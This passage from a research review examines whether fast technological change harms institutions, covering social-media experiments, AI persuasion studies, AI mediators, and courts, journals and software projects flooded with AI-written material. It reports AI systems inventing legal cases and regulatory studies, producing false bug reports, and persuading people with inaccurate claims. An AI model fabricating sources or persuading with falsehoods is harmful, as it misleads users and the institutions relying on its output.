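Effects of this kind can be large. Luke Miner's *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Diffusion* (2015), one of many studies cited in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), examined Malaysia's 2008 election, in which the governing coalition suffered its worst result in decades. Miner also relied on an accident of geography, in his case distance from the main internet cables. He estimated that the internet accounted for 6.6 percentage points of the swing against the coalition, nearly half of the total. The political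 change was rapid, but his estimate, like that of Guriev and colleagues, compares places with more internet access to places with less.

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) reviewed 496 articles on digital media and democracy in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and news consumption, especially in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, and these associations were stronger in established democracies.

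Speed alone doesn't explain this pattern. Many poorer countries went almost straight from no internet to smartphones, while richer ones spent two decades moving from desktop computers to phones. If speed were the main cause of the harm, the harm should be worst in the countries that changed fastest, and many of those were new democracies. The new democracies might have shown more harm if they had had less to gain from uncensored news.

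### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on very large experiments. The researchers assigned users to groups at random, so they did not have to rely on an accident of geography to create comparable groups.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote. Those who stayed off took less part in politics, mainly online. Their hostility to the other party, views on the issues, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate hardly changed.

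Other experiments changed what people saw on social media. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months. People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 users and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a random group of them. They also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

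Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "normal" feed in the ranking experiment probably contained less misinformation than usual. Some people are also concerned about Meta's involvement in the research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) addresses this concern more generally and cites earlier work comparing technology companies' influence on academics with that of tobacco companies.

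A newer experiment, run without the platform's help, did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser tool to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. For ten days, some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party and others saw more. The first group's feelings towards that party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and the second group's became about two points colder. The effect is small, but the experiment was also short. Taken together, all these experiments most likely mean that the content of a feed matters somewhat and that a few weeks away from a platform matters very little.

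None of the experiments could detect much of the harm to shared understanding that people fear. When one user leaves Facebook for six weeks, her friends, newspaper and senator stay on it. If social media changed politics by changing what journalists report and how candidates campaign, it would affect the people who left as much as those who stayed.

The experiments are even less informative about the speed of change. Facebook had existed for sixteen years by 2020, and users and newsrooms had had a long time to adjust to it, so removing it for six weeks cannot show what effects its arrival had.

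### Public attention to single topics

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, tracked how quickly topics rise and fall in public attention. The average time a hashtag stayed in Twitter's top fifty fell by about a third, from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Films, Google searches and phrases in a century of books also rose and fell more steeply over time. Scientific papers and Wikipedia did not show the same acceleration.

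Their explanation is a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. As people produce and consume more material, they use up their interest in each topic sooner and move on to the next. The acceleration in this model comes from the volume of material, so topics would last longer if people published less, even if posts still spread just as quickly.

Shorter attention is an important step in the argument that society can no longer settle what happened in one event before the next arrives, but the study measures only how long people talk about something, not whether they understand it. A hashtag that lasts twelve hours could leave people as well informed as one that lasts eighteen, particularly if they also read newspapers. In a follow-up study, researchers might ask people some weeks later what happened in events that had held public attention for different lengths of time.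 They would have to control for the events' importance, since important events hold attention longer and people remember them better anyway.

The pace of science and Wikipedia did not rise as it did elsewhere. Both have rules about what counts as established, and such rules may protect an institution from the general acceleration. Another possible explanation is that scientists and encyclopedia editors care about different topics from other people.

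### Robots and votes

Industrial robots generally work as programmed, and any political damage they cause comes from their effect on people's work. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for their attitudes to immigration, tradition and globalisation.

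Their measure of exposure is unusual because it includes a rate. It has three parts:

- the jobs that someone with this person's characteristics would probably have held before robots arrived
- how easily machines can do those jobs
- how fast the person's country was adopting robots that year

The first part uses the older labour market because robots may already have pushed some people out of the jobs they would otherwise have had, and a measure based on voters' present jobs would miss them.

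Something in a country's own economy could have both increased robot adoption and annoyed voters. To address this, an earlier version of the study predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries. It found that people more exposed to robot adoption were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Those results are closer to institutional damage than the votes are, since people who vote for a radical party are still taking part in elections.

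The study's measure includes the pace of automation but does not isolate its effect. It multiplies a worker's vulnerability by the rate at which their country adds robots, so a high score can mean that the worker is easily replaced or that robots are arriving fast. For example, a worker with a vulnerability of 0.8 in a country adding one robot per thousand workers gets the same score as a worker with a vulnerability of 0.4 in a country adding two. Countries that add robots fast also end up with many of them, so voters might be reacting to the number of robots rather than the pace.

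An older kind of automation hints at what a slow build-up might change. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), studied how American cities replaced telephone operators with dialling equipment between 1920 and 1940. In each city the change happened almost overnight. Ten years later, women who had been operators at the time were less likely to have a job, and those with jobs were more often in lower-paid work. Young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to find work as those before them, though in other jobs.

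The harm fell on people who were working as operators when the job was automated. Operators tended to be young and to leave after a few years, so a city that had spread the change over a decade could have relied on most of them leaving on their own. This is the best evidence in this section that a slower pace would have reduced harm, though no city tried it, and the institution affected is a labour market rather than a court or a parliament.

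### A study that would isolate speed

Nearly all of this research estimates the effect of a technology's presence by comparing places with more of it to places with less. Even studies that follow the same region over many years usually measure the effect of coverage rising from 20 per cent to 80, without accounting for whether the rise took two years or ten.

A simple equation makes the difference clearer:

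approval = a + b × coverage + c × recent rise in coverage

Here *b* is the effect of having the technology and *c* is the effect of getting it quickly. Suppose mobile internet covers 60 per cent of each of two regions. Two years ago it covered 10 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second, so coverage has risen by 50 points in the first and 10 in the second. If every point of coverage lowers approval of the government by 0.1 points, and every point added in the past two years lowers it by a further 0.05, approval is down by 8.5 points in the first region and 6.5 in the second. A study that leaves out the last term treats the two regions as identical and attributes part of the damage done by speed to the technology itself.

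If coverage then stays at 60 per cent, the extra damage should disappear after two years, leaving both regions down by 6 points. If the first region stayed worse off for good, that would support the strongest version of the claim about speed.

Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment, which would randomly assign regions to get a technology quickly or slowly, bring them all to the same final level, and keep measuring outcomes for years afterwards. The outcomes should be things such as how long courts take to decide cases and whether people can agree on basic facts. Approval of the government is a worse measure because it can fall for good reasons.

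The data of Guriev and colleagues could support an approximation. Lightning damages mobile networks and makes them more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with frequent storms. Guriev and colleagues used lightning records to help establish that mobile internet itself was lowering approval. The same records could be used to compare regions that reached the same coverage at different speeds for reasons unrelated to politics. Coverage would have to be equal because, on any given date, the stormy regions also have less internet. However, they reach the same coverage later, when phones and apps have changed.

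American television provides another natural experiment, because the government stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952, and cities without a station had to wait. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used these differences in timing to estimate that television caused between a quarter and a half of the later decline in turnout, largely because people switched from newspapers and radio, which had more political coverage. The study measures the effect of television arriving earlier or later, which is different from the effect of it spreading faster or slower. Sets were cheaper and programmes better by the time the late cities got their stations, so people there may have bought televisions faster than people in the early cities had. A further study could test whether turnout fell more in cities where ownership reached the same level faster.

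Regional comparisons also do not work for many of the institutions in question. A country has one national legislature and usually one supreme court, so regional differences in the speed of change cannot be used to study them. Researchers could compare countries instead, but there are fewer than two hundred, and they differ in far more than how fast they adopted a technology. Local courts, town councils, schools and newspapers are more promising because there are thousands of them and each faces new technology at its own pace.

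## Experiments on judgement and deliberation under pressure

Experiments can test one step in the argument about speed, that people judge worse when they have less time and more to read. Researchers cannot vary how long a country has to get used to AI, but they can give some people seven seconds to judge a headline and let others take as long as they like.

### Seven seconds to judge a headline

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed 1,012 people headlines from social media, half of them false, and asked whether each described something that had really happened. Some people answered once, with no time limit. The others first had to answer within seven seconds, about as long as it takes to read a headline, while memorising a pattern of dots. They then saw the headline again and answered a second time, without the time limit or the dots.

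People believed more of the false headlines in their hurried first answers than in their second answers, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The effect was modest. The published coefficients imply that someone who believed 30 per cent of false headlines in a hurry would believe about 23 per cent after a second look. The second answers were no more partisan than the first, contrary to some psychologists' argument that people use extra thinking time mainly to defend their own side.

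This result looks fairly solid. Bago and colleagues had already found the same pattern among 623 other people judging politically neutral headlines, and Sultan and colleagues reported in 2022 that time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. It is less clear how much of the original effect came from the time limit and how much from the dots.

The time pressure in these experiments is also different from rapid technological change. Someone who glances at each post for a few seconds could make the same mistakes in the twentieth year of social media as in the first.

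### More information

Experiments on information overload have produced less consistent results. In 1974, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn gave people different amounts of information about brands of detergent, and reported that those with more information chose worse but felt more satisfied. Critics pointed out that someone choosing among more brands is less likely to pick the best one by luck. J. Edward Russo reanalysed the data and concluded that more information had helped.

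In the best-known experiment on having too many options, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a jam-tasting stall in a grocery shop. When the stall offered 6 jams, 30 per cent of the people who stopped at it went on to buy one, compared with 3 per cent when it offered 24. That is a very large effect, but when Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on the question in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, because extra options put people off in some experiments and attracted them in others.

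Shoppers offered many jams can ignore most of them, but people may find it harder to cope with a large amount of material that somebody has chosen in order to change their minds.

### Persuasion by AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

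The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed people's ratings by more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI's methods and practising against it, with no clear improvement. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed:

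| | Average message | Average wait for a reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coached debaters | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 words | Under 1 second | – |

The researchers both slowed and shortened the AI's messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of volume. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly emphasise the volume of information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The software also slowed the humans, who could not paste in text and could not start typing until the other person had replied.

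Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when that partner made more false claims (a correlation of 0.05). This is the most worrying result for shared understanding because it suggests people don't filter out falsehoods when they receive a lot of information quickly. But the main measure was whether people changed their opinions, not whether their new opinions were worse. Someone who hears 37 mostly true claims may end up better informed, and some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans.

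The systems did what the researchers asked. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. So obedient AI can influence what people think and do, at least for a while. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

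However, "speed" here means how fast a system writes, which is a fixed ability of the technology. If AI had taken fifty years to become this persuasive, it would persuade people just as well, unless they had used the time to learn to resist it.

### Groups when the right answer changes

People also learn by watching others. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) had 699 people play an online game with three slot machines, either alone or in groups whose members could see one another's choices. One machine paid best on average for the first 40 of the 70 rounds, and then a different machine became the best.

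In the easy version, the machines paid very different amounts, and larger groups adapted to the change better than small groups or people playing alone. In a harder version, where the payouts were closer, groups did better than people playing alone before the change but worse for about four rounds after it. Larger groups were also more likely to get stuck on the old machine. In the hardest version, group size made little difference.

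Conformity explains much of this. Toyokawa and colleagues estimated how strongly players followed the majority, using an exponent θ. Roughly, if six other players choose machine A and four choose machine B, the chance that someone who copies will choose A is

6^θ ÷ (6^θ + 4^θ)

If θ is 1, the chance of copying A is 60 per cent, the same as A's share of the players. The average estimate of θ was 1.65 in the easy version, which gives a chance of 66 per cent, and 3 in the harder one, which gives 77 per cent. People who find it hard to judge for themselves therefore exaggerate the majority's lead when they copy. In a group of three, two players may try something new at the same moment and break the habit, but it is much less likely that most of a large group will do so at once.

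The experiment shows that the danger in Alan Rogers's model, that copied knowledge goes out of date, affects real people. But the damage was small and brief, and the groups were ahead of the lone players again by the last few rounds. The result also comes from only 132 people who played the harder version.

The researchers also did not vary the speed of change. The best machine changed once, abruptly, in every game, and the difficulty of telling the machines apart made large groups inflexible. To test speed, they could let the payouts drift to the same new values over five rounds in some games and thirty in others. If large groups got stuck only after the faster drift, that would be direct evidence that speed matters.

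### Can AI make deliberation faster?

If people judge worse in a hurry, making careful discussion quicker should help. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator for this purpose, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

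Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the winner of this simulated election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. This lead is modest, and the human mediators were a weak benchmark because they were ordinary participants with brief training and the promise of a bonus. In other groups, people's views moved closer together after they used the machine, but not after people simply exchanged opinions. The researchers replicated the main findings with a representative sample of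 British residents.

The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the AI mediator wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a group still spent about fifteen minutes on each question, because its members had to write, read, rank and criticise. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the general point that AI speeds up mediation without reducing participants' work, so human attention remains the limit.

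The same limit applies to slower public decisions. The essay describes how American patients, doctors and experts took twenty years to work out new rules for allocating donated kidneys. If they spent most of that time gathering evidence and bargaining, a machine that drafted statements in seconds would have saved them very little time.

Later experiments put AI into live group chats, with mixed results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In some groups, an AI system that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and argued against early agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5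 per cent of the groups with AI and 32.6 per cent of those without.

This is a large improvement in accuracy, though its true size is uncertain because each condition had 46 groups. The groups with AI were no faster, sending about as many messages as the others and taking about as long to reply to one another.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, yet participants preferred having them. Many said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The AI also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points.

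A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. The hiring task has a right answer, which groups miss when members keep facts to themselves. An AI that gets people to share those facts can help. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that the least forthcoming member of a group shared more new facts when the group had an AI facilitator than when it had no facilitator. The charity task has no right answer, and people may disagree about it even when they know all the facts.

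AI facilitators can also give people more to read, which can easily add to the overload they are meant to relieve. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, human facilitators sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, or roughly 80 words in total, while the AI sent seven messages of about 79 words each, or roughly 550. The AI's messages may still have been worth reading.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a discussion sped up by AI will be less representative.

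### From small groups to institutions

These experiments gave people minutes or hours to do tasks they had never done before, mostly with strangers. Legislatures have committees, expert staff and rules that require several votes on a bill, and newspapers have editors who check reporters' hurried work. These safeguards exist partly because people make mistakes under pressure, and they may prevent much of the harm seen in the experiments. But institutions can also make the pressure worse, for instance when a newspaper rewards reporters for publishing first. Such experiments can't show which effect is stronger, or how a legislature or newspaper would change its habits over ten years.

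Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, goes well beyond this evidence, arguing that AI is pushing society into a state in which individuals, institutions and even governments have too much to process and can no longer decide well. In this account, overloaded institutions then govern AI badly, which adds to the overload. This is a version of the claim that change damages an institution's ability to decide and learn.

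The experiments on headlines give some support to the first step in the argument, that overloaded people think less carefully and are easier to mislead. But Lahlou also writes that overload "paralyzes institutions". Lahlou's evidence is research by Ben Green (2021) on policies that require officials to check the decisions of algorithms. These policies can fail because the officials can't examine such complex systems properly. This is a weakness in one kind of supervision, but it does not show that overload has paralysed a legislature or government.

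Lahlou's idea of overload is also very broad, covering fake videos, disputes about fairness, fear of losing one's job and doubts about the meaning of life. The paper gives inequality as an example of a neglected question, but legislators who do nothing about it may understand the problem and disagree about the answer. The evidence for overload would be stronger if, among similar institutions, those with more to process made worse decisions and improved when they got more staff or fewer cases.

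## Courts, science and software projects receiving AI-written material

Courts, scientific journals and software projects have to deal with whatever people send them. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing lawsuits, papers and reports of software flaws, but people still do most of the checking, and the effort that takes has fallen much less. In an early example, Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, recount that the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times its usual number of stories in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting any. A federal court can't stop accepting cases, and only Congress can give it more judges.

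### How a queue grows

Suppose a court can decide 100 cases a week. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others, so a few are usually waiting. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average number of cases in the system is

arrivals ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If an institution can handle 100 cases a week and 80 arrive, the average queue is 80 ÷ 20, or 4 cases. If 95 arrive, it is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so about a fifth more work makes the queue nearly five times as long. At 100 arrivals or more, the backlog grows without limit. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an institution near its limit can seem to be coping until a modest increase overwhelms it.

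The average queue at 95 arrivals is the same whether the rise from 80 took a month or ten years. The speed of the rise matters only if the court can expand in the meantime, as the court whose new cases tripled could.

### Fabricated cases and genuine ones

People often use "slop" for two problems, worthless material and too much material. Fabricated citations are an example of worthless material. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, had recorded more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025. He said the pace rose that year from about two a week to two or three a day.

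A lawyer who asks for precedents wants real ones, so these systems were not doing what their users wanted. The problem may also be fairly easy to fix, since a search of a legal database can show in seconds that a case does not exist.

When a court has no time to hear a true and well-written claim, the problem is harder to solve than errors in AI-written filings, because more accurate AI would not help. Of these two problems, only the lack of time is evidence about AI that works as intended.

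### More people suing without a lawyer

For about twenty years, people without lawyers were involved in roughly 11 per cent of American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8 per cent in the year to September 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025.

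AI probably explains much of the increase. The increase was largest in civil rights and consumer credit cases, where starting a case mainly requires telling a clear story, and close to zero in patent and securities cases, which require long expert work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a similar pattern. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by only 0.5 percentage points in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security appeals, where lawyers working for capped fees handle most claims.

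Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026, and it wrongly flagged only one of 800 earlier complaints. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied civil rights and some other cases brought by people without lawyers, and estimated that 13.9 per cent of the recent complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. That is too few to explain the whole increase in self-represented plaintiffs, since there are about a third fewer of them at the old share than there are today. However, some people may have rewritten the AI's text or used AI only for advice.

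Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that none of this research proves that AI caused the increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he suggests that rising consumer debt could also have driven people into court, and notes that filings by self-represented people rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. Debt may well explain some of the increase, as foreclosure cases also rose. But people in debt usually come to court as defendants, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell.

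By the simplest measure, the courts have kept up so far. Cases brought by people without lawyers are as likely to end within 180 days as they were before the pandemic, and their outcomes suggest that the quality of the cases has hardly changed. But judges and clerks have more to do. By the second quarter of 2025, the total number of motions, responses, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases was 158 per cent above its earlier average. There were more cases, and the average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Judges may be working longer hours or giving each case less thought, but these records don't measure either.

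The flood of debt-collection lawsuits in American state courts is a worse precedent. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how technology made it easy for companies to buy unpaid debts and sue for them. The number of suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 per cent of the people sued lose automatically because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. Some courts passed cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence.

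This looks like real damage to the courts' ability to decide cases, and the software did what the collectors wanted. But the increase took twenty years, which gave the courts plenty of time to expand, and they mostly didn't. A slower increase would probably not have prevented the damage.

### An arms race between litigants

Each lawsuit may also take more work. Curl and colleagues, who expect AI to spread through society gradually like earlier technologies, argue that cheaper legal work will not necessarily make winning a case cheaper. A litigant needs a better case than her opponent's, so if both sides use AI to write twice as many motions, neither gains much and the judge has twice as many to read.

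Their historical example is discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange documents. Computers made documents easier to search, but they also produced far more documents to search through. Lawyers could drive up an opponent's costs by requesting too much or by burying the useful pages among thousands of useless ones. One association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page that anyone showed at trial. (Its members had an interest in making discovery look wasteful.)

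The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, which Curl and colleagues call a very rough but conservative estimate. This kind of arms race comes from the rules of litigation, so it would happen at any speed, though a slow one would give courts time to set page limits or appoint neutral experts.

### Scientific publishing

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before publication, has accepted computer science review and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. Review papers summarise existing research, and position papers argue for a view. arXiv's staff said that AI had made such papers quick to write, and that they were receiving hundreds of review papers a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. The change left the checking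 to journals and conferences, which were also short of reviewers.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 papers in 2025, compared with about 9,500 in 2020. Much of this growth is due to the popularity of AI as a subject, since submissions had already nearly tripled between 2017 and 2020, before anyone could use a chatbot to write a paper.

A study of about two million preprints, published by Kusumegi and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, gives better evidence on writing. Scientists who seemed to have started using language models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50 per cent more on two sites for biology and social science. Complex, polished prose was a sign of a better paper before AI, but a sign of a worse one among papers written with AI help. Reviewers therefore have more to read and have lost a quick clue to quality.

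Conferences recruit most of their reviewers from among the authors, so the number of potential reviewers grows with the number of authors. But if the same authors each write twice as many papers, every reviewer has twice the work. Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another large AI conference. The reviews get done, but the conference may not be getting the expert judgement it asked for.

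### What a crowded field learns

More papers do not necessarily mean faster progress, even if all of them are sound. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) and found that as a field publishes more each year, its scientists give a larger share of their citations to already famous papers. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

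Their explanation is that scientists with too much to read fall back on well-known papers. A new idea needs enough people to notice and discuss it, which is less likely if thousands of others appear in the same month. This overload is more serious than a long queue, because a field can fail to learn from its papers even when journals process every one on time.

When Chu and Evans write that new ideas arrive too fast, they mean that a field publishes many papers each year. The difficulty comes from the level of output, so a field that had published 100,000 papers a year for decades would have the same difficulty as one that had just reached that number.

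In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao and colleagues examined the use of AI in research across 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another 22 per cent less.

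Scientists who use AI probably move towards questions with plenty of data because AI works best on them. Each scientist can gain from tools that work properly while science as a whole explores less. Ambitious scientists may also be more likely to take up AI, which would explain part of AI users' success. But AI would draw research towards questions with plenty of data however gradually scientists adopted it.

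### Reports of software flaws

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, but only a few people maintain it. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, totalling more than $100,000 for 87 genuine reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15 per cent of reports used to be genuine. In 2025 the figure fell below 5 per cent, as people sent long, confident, AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. He stopped the rewards at the end of January 2026.

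Rewards for finding software flaws attract careless reports when AI makes them quick to write. Suppose a genuine flaw earns $1,000 and a careless report has a 3 per cent chance of being right. The report is worth $30 on average. Few people would spend two days writing it for that, but with AI it might take ten minutes. The maintainers may then need hours to show that it is wrong.

By April 2026, Stenberg said that worthless reports had become rare, but he was receiving more reports than ever. Many were very good, and he spent hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux operating system, said his team had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Since Linux saw the same change, better AI tools probably explain more of it than the end of curl's rewards.

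Here the AI systems work as intended and still strain the people who receive their output. Speed also matters more than in the other cases. Old software contains a limited number of undiscovered flaws, and maintainers who could fix ten years' worth of them over ten years can't keep up if AI finds them in one. If this explanation is right, the strain should ease once AI has found most of the old flaws, unless programmers add new ones just as quickly. Meanwhile, maintainers can't safely let the reports wait, because criminals with similar tools may find the same flaws.

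Courts are different. New disputes arise every year, so they have no fixed stock of claims to work through.

### Public consultations

Governments often ask for public comments before they make a rule. In June 2025, the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles rejected proposed limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a campaign had used an AI-powered service to generate the comments. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to the agency. Using people's names without their knowledge is misuse, so this is not a case of AI serving lawful users. It is also unclear how much the comments influenced the vote, because the gas industry was lobbying in other ways.

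A British service called Objector is a closer example of the problem of accurate material in large volumes. For £45, it helps people find legal grounds to oppose a neighbour's building plans. Each objection may be sincere and relevant, and the planning office has to consider it. Such a service could slow planning decisions however quickly or slowly people adopt it, because the number of planners depends on council budgets.

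### "How AI Destroys Institutions"

So far, the institution has been receiving AI-written material from outside. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, are more worried about institutions that use AI for their own work. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Institutions last because they adapt. To do so they need expertise that people pass on, decisions that people can question, and trust among their members.
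2. AI erodes expertise. People hand tasks to it and lose their skills, and beginners never acquire them.
3. AI cuts decision-making short. It hides rules and moral choices inside software, and it will not risk its job to object to a bad order.
4. AI isolates people, because they turn to it instead of to colleagues and neighbours.
5. Institutions will adopt it widely anyway, because it saves time and money, and those pressures will weaken any rules for using it carefully.

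Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* reports the conclusion that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" and the view that in most instances the AI is working as intended.

Some of the evidence concerns faulty AI rather than AI that does what it is told. According to reports, an AI system at the American drug regulator invented studies. In a survey about "workslop", AI-written work that creates more work for whoever receives it, about half of recipients thought less of the sender's ability. Better AI might solve both problems.

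The argument about hidden rules applies even when an AI system makes no errors. In one imagined case, a government tells a citizen that she owes $100,000 in back taxes but can't explain how its AI system reached the figure. Even if the figure is correct, she can't check it or argue that the rule behind it is unfair.

Most of Hartzog and Silbey's premises would hold however quickly institutions adopted AI. They link the damage to how much AI an institution uses. If a court slowly replaced its junior clerks with software over thirty years, it would still end up without senior staff who had learned the work as juniors. A slower change would give the court more time to notice the loss and train people another way, but Hartzog and Silbey expect the pressure to save money to prevent this.

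In support of the second premise, they argue that AI can only look backwards because it learns from existing data. Speed matters more to this point, because a backward-looking system is a worse guide the faster the world changes, like the copied knowledge in Alan Rogers's model. But developers can retrain a system, sometimes faster than an institution can rewrite its handbook.

Their argument also implies, though they do not develop the point, that an institution could fail at a pace of change it would once have survived. If AI makes institutions less able to adapt, it lowers the adaptation rate *a* in the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

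The conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. Hartzog and Silbey give many examples of harm but do not measure how well any institution worked before and after it adopted AI. They concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and they cite Robert Putnam's finding that American civic life began to decline in the 1960s, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further decline AI caused. The fifth premise also does not allow for partial adoption, such as a court using AI to translate documents but forbidding it in sentencing.

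### Raising the capacity to check

Institutions that receive much more material can respond by adding capacity, and a small increase can help a great deal. In the queue with 95 arrivals a week, raising capacity from 100 cases a week to 115 cuts the average number of cases waiting or being handled from 19 to about 5.

Institutions have already tried several measures:

- *Fees* make people think before they send something. IJCAI, an AI conference, charged $100 in 2026 for papers whose authors had also submitted others. But federal courts already charge $405 to file a lawsuit, which did not prevent the recent increase, and a higher fee would keep out poor people with good claims.
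- *Identity checks* discourage fake or careless submissions. Since January 2026, an address at a university has no longer been enough to let a first-time author post on arXiv. Newcomers without a publishing record need an established author to vouch for them, which is harder for outsiders.
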